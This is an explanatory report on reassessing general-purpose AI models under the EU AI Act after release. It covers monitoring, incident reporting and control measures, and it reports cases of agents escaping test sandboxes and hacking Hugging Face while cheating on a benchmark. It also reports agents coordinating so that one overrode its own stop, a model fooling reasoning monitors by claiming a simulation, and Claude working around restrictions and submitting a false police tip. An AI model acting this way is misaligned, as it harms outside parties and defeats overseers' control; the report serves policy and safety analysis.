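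To address the risk that a model has a hidden objective, a provider can assume the worst about the model and ask whether its safeguards would still prevent serious harm. This is the idea behind AI control, which limits what a model can do and monitors it closely enough that people could stop it even if it were working against them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this can limit the risk as long as the safeguards hold, although it leaves open whether the model has a hidden objective. A provider could still rely on AI control when deciding whether to release a model, if it had first tested the safeguards against a model trying to get past them.

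## How risks change or appear outside the release assessment

A release assessment covers a model as it was during a few weeks of testing, with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. Even sound test results can become outdated if the provider later retrains the model, a customer connects it to a payment system, or someone finds a way past a filter that had worked until then. Some models also cause harm earlier, while they are still being tested.

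### What the provider changes

Providers keep training their models after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year or so in ChatGPT, mostly to its personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training meant to change one quality can also change others, because the same weights produce the rest of the model's behaviour.

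Later versions can also be safer. Anthropic built a simulated copy of a hacking exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

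A provider can also change a model's behaviour without further training. Editing the system prompt takes minutes and can affect every conversation at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports how readily a model attacked the infrastructure around it during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions.

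That is good for ChatGPT's users, but it also means the same weights could be a hundred times more dangerous in other software. For example, if a model attacks its surroundings in one run in 2,000 inside the finished product and one in 20 outside it, a tester who runs the product 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing no attacks.

The tools a model can use determine how far the effects of its mistakes can spread. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of external tools as the critical difference between an AI agent and a language model on its own. A model that can only write text might draft a fraudulent email, but one with access to an email account can also send it.

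The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Without internet access, the same behaviour could not have reached anyone outside the exercise. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

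A provider that gives its model a browser has had little official help in deciding whether its earlier assessment still applies. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, autonomous tool use or behaviour that changes while a system is running.

### What changes in use

Users can give a model more computing power than the testers did, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, and found that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A test that stopped after an hour might have shown only that the model had not yet solved the exercise. OpenAI found that agents using very high reasoning effort were the main drivers of its own incident, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they used more.

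Several models working together can also behave differently from one working alone. In OpenAI's incident, agents assigned to separate tasks started leaving each other messages. One agent stopped because it judged that running code on an outside company's servers was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A test of the first agent alone would have shown that it stopped, but not that another agent's message could make it continue.

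More users means more failures, even if the failure rate stays the same. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, by OpenAI's count, five times as many as in late 2023. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in ten million each week, that growth would raise the number harmed from 10 a week to 50. New users also bring new uses. OpenAI noticed that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work.

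Safeguards can weaken as attackers share ways to get around them. These may be as simple as rewording a request, as Angell and colleagues showed in their experiments.

Safeguards that monitor a model can fail too. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its past incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A provider whose risk assessment relied on the review monitors would have overestimated its protection.

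### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

Other companies can change a model by fine-tuning it, and even a little training can have a large effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The modified model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

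Under the Commission's one-third test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The table applies the test to the earlier example, a dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens using 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

| Change by another company | Extra training compute | Share of the original | New provider? |
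|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, tools or filters | None | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^19 | Less than a millionth | No |
| Further training on 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^24 | About 7% | No |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

The line for this model is at 5 trillion tokens, so almost all ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it. If the company doing the fine-tuning doesn't know how much compute the original training used and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the line at a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For this model, that would lower the line from 5 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion.

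The Commission uses a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation, so companies that modify large models would reach a fixed threshold with less additional data. It gives the modifier the heavier duties because it expects a modification above the threshold to change systemic risk in ways that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

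By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee smaller modifications when it assesses its model. This is a heavy responsibility for a provider that publishes its weights, because it can't see what people do with them or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, the Commission may count the provider as the one making the change. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

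The rule is weak because computation is a poor measure of danger. The 6,000 examples in the experiment with GPT-4o would be a negligible share of a frontier model's training data. Someone who used a similarly small dataset to remove a model's safeguards would also be far below the rule's threshold, even if the model became much more dangerous.

The European Commission's FAQ makes the compute test sound like a firm rule, although the Commission could reply that the test is only indicative and that the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly. According to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A small company that used less would reasonably conclude that it was not a provider.

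There is still a good case for a high threshold, because thousands of companies fine-tune models for customer service or translation, and few of them could carry out a systemic-risk assessment. A company below the threshold may still have duties for the product it builds, but the rules for AI systems may not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose safeguards somebody has removed. The Commission has left open the possibility of changing its approach as modifications use more computation.

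### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

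OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trials were a poor check for flattery because they measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

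A better release assessment could very probably have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the release review had no test for it. Even without such a test, expert testers raised a warning during the review. OpenAI later began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

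An assessment of the original GPT-4o in May 2024 could not have revealed a fault that later training introduced. The Act's duties for model providers did not yet apply in April 2025, but the guidelines would treat the original and its later versions as one model.

### Grok's changed instructions in 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on the social network X. Four days later, xAI publicly apologized and blamed an update to the software that fed instructions to the bot, not the underlying language model. The instructions, which had been active for 16 hours, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, so extremist posts could draw extremist replies.

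The weights had not changed, so a certificate tied to their hash would have remained valid throughout. An assessment at release could hardly have caught the problem, because these instructions were not in use then.

A test of the new instructions probably would have caught the problem. If even 1% of replies had been seriously offensive, a trial on 300 real posts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one such reply. The trial would have needed to include hostile posts, because polite test questions would not have given Grok a hostile tone to copy.

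Testing can't catch problems in changes that bypass it. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for xAI's Grok without authorisation, and it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process. A more demanding review would have made no difference, but technical controls on who could edit the instructions might have prevented the change.

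### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In OpenAI's case, the testing itself caused the harm. During internal hacking evaluations, its models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They escaped through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file |
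| 26 May | An agent uses Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory; agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials, exploit unknown flaws and gain control of servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads investigators to the agents' activity and then to Hugging Face |
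| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a very difficult test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

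Most agents soon got the right answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face. They had read the test's public code and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they gained nothing from days of hacking.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release assessment was due. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A release assessment for a model like Sol could include an impossible task in a flawed test environment, to see whether the model stops or looks for a way out of the environment. OpenAI could run that test safely only if the flawed environment was inside a secure one.

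Better monitoring would have helped more. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning, but it did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had also seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant these were.

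The Hugging Face breach was one of several lapses in containment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, a day before disclosing the breach, OpenAI had described another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) called the Hugging Face intrusion the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic later found that one of its models had broken into outside systems during an evaluation in January 2026.

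### The false police tip and other actions at Anthropic

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

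The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission. The harm was small, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person well before anyone knew its source.

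Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported the case. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal and attributed most of them to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

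A better release assessment could have caught some of this. Testers can build an imitation tip line, ask a model to demonstrate the page and see whether it presses "submit". They can't imitate every sensitive form on the internet, but persistence is a general tendency, so varied tests have a fair chance of finding it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could also have taken the simpler precaution of blocking the model from submitting forms on live sites, since asking it to invent activities for random pages made an inappropriate submission quite likely.

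Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so in this case a released model misbehaved in the company's internal work. By contrast, the four earlier break-ins by Claude models occurred during hacking evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

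Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one, which may help with the next model but could not have protected the people affected by the evaluations themselves. Protecting them required isolating the evaluations from the internet, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents.

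Finding such incidents afterwards is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found no further cases as serious.

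## How assessment continues after release

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess a model before release and to keep checking it for as long as it is on the market. They use light, frequent tests and monitoring, and repeat the full assessment when something important changes.

### Lighter tests and monitoring

The lighter tests that a provider runs during development continue after release. In its Safety and Security Framework, the provider chooses and justifies what triggers them, such as a date, a wider group of users, a new tool or an increase in the computing power the model may use to answer. The template framework from METR (2025) follows the same approach. A provider might, for example, run a short set of hacking tasks every month and again whenever it doubles the time the model may spend reasoning. If the results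 look worrying, the provider has to test more widely or repeat the full assessment.

These tests mainly catch changes that the provider makes or plans for. To find out what else is happening, it must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about the model's abilities, tendencies and effects in use. If the provider runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. The Code lists 11 example methods, which a provider must consider but does not have to use:

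- collecting user feedback, anonymous reports and incident forms, and talking regularly to affected groups;
- paying people who find flaws, setting up community-run tests and supporting academic research;
- searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model, and recording breaches of its terms of use;
- analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and checking things outsiders cannot see, such as hidden written reasoning.

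The provider must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access must include the written reasoning of both versions where available. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

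### When the provider must repeat the full assessment

A provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

- A condition that the report itself named as a reason to reconsider has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools.
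- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence shows that the original tests were a poor guide to real use, or testing methods have improved materially.

The last two can apply even if nobody has changed the model. When one company's model breaks out of a test environment, competitors with similar models may have to reconsider their own reports.

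An update requires another full assessment, although the provider can reuse any parts of the previous one that still hold. If the provider is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the report before the change reaches the market. If something else prompts the update, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The model can stay on the market meanwhile, unless the provider concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable.

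Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. The exception for an upcoming release depends on a launch that may never happen. For example, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the month of its planned launch.

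The provider must review the Framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. The review must cover any failures to follow the Framework since the last review, and whether the Framework's procedures will suit the models the provider expects to have over the next year.

This schedule resembles the one that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. They warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, respond to releases and incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing software settings automatically and continuously. The Code is weakest on continuous monitoring because it lets providers choose which methods to use.

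### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code adds deadlines for the initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
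| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for the first report starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects, and cannot prove, that the model caused the harm. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, what is known about the model's part and what the provider is doing about it. A full analysis of the causes can follow later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

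Reporting deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that monitors its models poorly can learn of incidents very late and still meet every deadline. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. Under the Code, the five days allowed for reporting a serious breach would have started about seven months after the event. A provider that did not look for incidents could be breaking its monitoring commitment, but the AI Office would find that much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

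It is also unclear which incidents are serious enough to report. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to property, among other results, but does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. The Code lists them, but provides that the Act's definition prevails if the two differ. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

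OpenAI notified the EU authorities about that intrusion. It did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

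The provider also investigates its own incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation, and notes that the public has learned of recent incidents through researchers, breached companies, government testers and the AI companies' own disclosures. An outside investigator could ask why earlier warnings did not reach the right people, whereas a company investigating itself may answer that question too leniently.

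Near misses are even easier to overlook because the Code does not require a separate report when a model nearly causes a serious incident. Providers must send the AI Office data on near misses only if the near misses seem connected to an incident that did happen, though a near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the rules for personal data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. It leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. If the AI Office responded to most reports with an investigation, companies would have a strong reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

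### Adding a tool to a released model

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 1 June 2027. At first the model can search the web but cannot act on it. In August, the company decides to let the model send emails and make purchases from users' accounts, starting on Monday 4 October. Ignoring public holidays, the schedule could look like this:

| Date | What the provider does |
|---|---|
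| August | Decides that the tool is a material change, and writes new risk scenarios |
| 6 September – 1 October | Tests the model with the tool for 20 business days, with external evaluators |
| 1 October | Finds the risks acceptable and approves the updated Model Report |
| 4 October | Launches the tool and starts monitoring how people use it |
| 8 October | Has given the AI Office access to the updated report by this date |
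| 8 April 2028 | Must have sent the next regular update, unless an exception applies |
| 1 June 2028 | Must have reviewed its Framework |

The provider can reuse its June test of how much the model knows about nerve agents, but the model can now order chemicals, so the provider has to reconsider its conclusion about the risk of chemical weapons.

The provider must finish the report before the launch but can share it with the AI Office up to five business days after approving it. The tool could therefore be in use for four days before the Office sees the assessment. If the Office accepts a delay of 15 more business days, it would get an interim version first, and the full report could arrive as late as 29 October.

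Suppose that on 28 October the model breaks into a hospital's server while carrying out a user's task. The hospital complains, and on 9 November the provider's staff suspect that their model was responsible. The initial report is due by 14 November, 17 days after the breach. If the provider files the report that day and the incident remains unresolved, it must send an update by 12 December. The breach would also be a reason to reassess the model and perhaps to review the Framework early.

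If the provider had decided in August that the tool was not a material change, it could have launched it at once. The Code requires signatories to keep track of such key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, but not to announce them. The Office might not have heard about the tool until the regular update on 1 December.

### Who decides what is material

The Code does not define "material", and the provider is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. The provider has an incentive to play down a change, because calling it material can delay a launch by a month or more.

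Even an honest provider may misjudge whether a change matters, since it sometimes has to test the change to find out. For example, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, though OpenAI had thought it was an improvement.

Small changes can also add up. If five updates each raise a model's score on a set of hacking tasks by two points, the provider might consider each one immaterial, even though the total increase is ten points. The six-monthly report update should reveal this, because the provider must compare the model with the one in its last report. But these report updates are required only for a provider's most capable models.

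A provider could reduce both problems by defining "material" in its Framework before it has a particular launch to protect. For example, the definition could include any tool that lets the model spend money or change outside systems, and any rise of three points since the last full assessment. The AI Office could then check the provider's decision against that definition.

The Office would still need to verify the facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The Commission has begun to ask some relevant questions. After the recent incidents, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments and about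 reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### What logs and downloads leave out

Even a diligent provider can see only part of what its model does. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and some business customers insist that the provider keep no record of their conversations. The Code therefore suggests analysing metadata, such as the time and length of a request, and logging in ways that protect privacy. Metadata can reveal an account that sends 10,000 requests in an hour, but it probably won't reveal one carefully worded request for help with a weapon.

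Reading only a sample of conversations protects most users' privacy but can easily miss a rare problem. If 50 conversations involve a particular kind of serious misuse and the provider reads a random 1% of all conversations, there is about a 60% chance that it will read none of the 50.

Downloaded weights are much harder to monitor and control, because the provider has no logs and cannot suspend users or add filters. It can still look for traces of misuse in malware, online forums and software repositories, but if it finds something alarming, it can do little more than take down the download page.

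Under the Code's definitions, post-market monitoring lasts until the provider stops making the model available on the market. A provider that removed an open-weight model from its website could argue that its monitoring duty had ended, even if thousands of copies were still running. The Code's security commitment also ends for a model once its weights are public, since weights that anyone can download no longer need protection from theft.

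Publishing a model's weights makes outside testing easier. Researchers can examine the model without the company's permission, and they can keep the same version for years to compare with later ones. But finding a flaw is less useful when nobody can fix every copy. Assessors therefore have to test an open-weight model more thoroughly before release, including whether people can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

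Companies that do not sign the Code are not bound by its schedule or deadlines, since they can show compliance by other methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. A non-signatory could, for example, propose annual updates and argue that its monitoring makes more frequent ones unnecessary. The AI Office could judge that argument against the Code, but missing the Code's five-day deadline would not in itself break the law. This matters particularly for open-weight models, because two of their best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed.

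### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release, which the Code lists among its example safeguards, limits the harm a model can do while its provider is still learning about it. A provider can start with vetted users and expand access as monitoring results come in, or offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights.

Suppose a model causes serious harm once in every ten million requests. A first release stage of two million requests has only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. A second stage of 20 million has an 86% chance and would cause about two cases of harm on average. If the provider skipped these stages and went straight to two billion requests, the average would be about 200 cases.

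In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, making it available to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

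The restriction gave defenders about two months' head start and Anthropic time to prepare safeguards. However, the early users' experience may not have been a good guide to public use, because organisations chosen to fix software have little reason to attack the safeguards, whereas some members of the public will. Expanding access gradually to more varied users would provide better evidence than going from a small group of trusted organisations to everyone.

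Staging also does nothing about harm during a company's own tests, such as the later attacks by Mythos 5 on real systems.

### Placing evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see changes before they reach customers. They could ask why staff called a new tool immaterial, or notice a warning in the logs that managers had missed. This makes them a promising way to address providers judging their own changes.

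In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced an arrangement with four groups, each with an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For evaluators with access under the Code's monitoring rules, a delay of more than 30 business days would need an exceptional reason, though even those six weeks are a long time to wait for a warning about a model in use.

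Both arrangements are weaker than bank examination, because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot send them away, whereas these evaluators are there by agreement with the company. The agreed scope can also leave out the system where the next problem occurs. And because METR works with both companies, if it overlooks a particular kind of risk at one, it may overlook it at the other.

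In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations. It is also developing a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These scores could help the Office decide how much weight to give an embedded team's report, but it would also need to see the unredacted version to rely on the report fully.

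### Approving changes in advance

One way to avoid arguing about every update is to approve planned changes in advance, as the United States does for AI-based medical devices. When a manufacturer applies for authorisation, it can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other changes go through the usual process.

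The FDA authorised an early example in February 2020, an AI system that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems include a similar idea for systems that keep learning after sale.

A Model Report already contains part of such a plan because it outlines the next six months of development. The provider could add a test and a limit for each planned change. For instance, it might commit to launching a shopping tool only if instructions planted on websites hijacked the model in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

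Such plans would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model than for heart ultrasound software. The ultrasound software has one purpose, so testers know what a good result looks like and can check for it after every update. A change to a general-purpose model can affect behaviour that nobody thought to include in the plan, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Advance plans therefore suit new tools and filters better than further training, because tools and filters don't change the model's weights. The provider should still test the complete product after adding them.

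The AI Office has no power to approve model changes in advance. It could comment on a provider's plan during their regular contact, but a formal approval that protected the provider from later enforcement would probably require new legislation.

### The cost for smaller providers

Repeated assessment could take a lot of time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had needed 20 business days of testing, done in sequence, that would have taken 100 days, or about 40% of a working year. The actual time should be shorter, because providers can reuse results that still hold, test several risks at once and skip the full process for changes that do not undermine their justification. An emergency fix that only strengthens a safeguard would not normally have to wait for a new report.

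Outside testing would cost a significant amount, but much less than training. Training a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips at 50% utilisation, or about $11 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Two outside assessments a year, at the price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic audit, would cost $0.6–1.2 million, or roughly 5–11% of the training cost. The provider's own staff and computing power would add to the cost of testing.

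Shortly before the Code appeared, 46 companies complained about the AI Act as a whole and asked for a two-year delay, objecting to "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The group included large companies such as Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, and its complaint was not specifically about reassessing models, so it is weak evidence of what the Code costs a small developer.

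The Code makes some allowances for smaller companies. They can write less detailed Model Reports, make one board member, rather than a committee, responsible for overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and external evaluation. They can also share testing methods and equipment with other providers. The incident deadlines are the same for everyone, which is reasonable because a hospital attacked by a model needs a quick response however small the model's provider is.

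The objection will become stronger if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same, because smaller companies will then train models that exceed it but are far from the most advanced. A company's size is a poor guide to how often its model needs testing, since a small team can build a dangerous model. The rule for similarly safe models is a better basis for relief, because it reduces the work when there is evidence that a model adds little risk. Its main drawback for newcomers is that it requires a safe reference model that the company knows well, which a company releasing its first model may not have.
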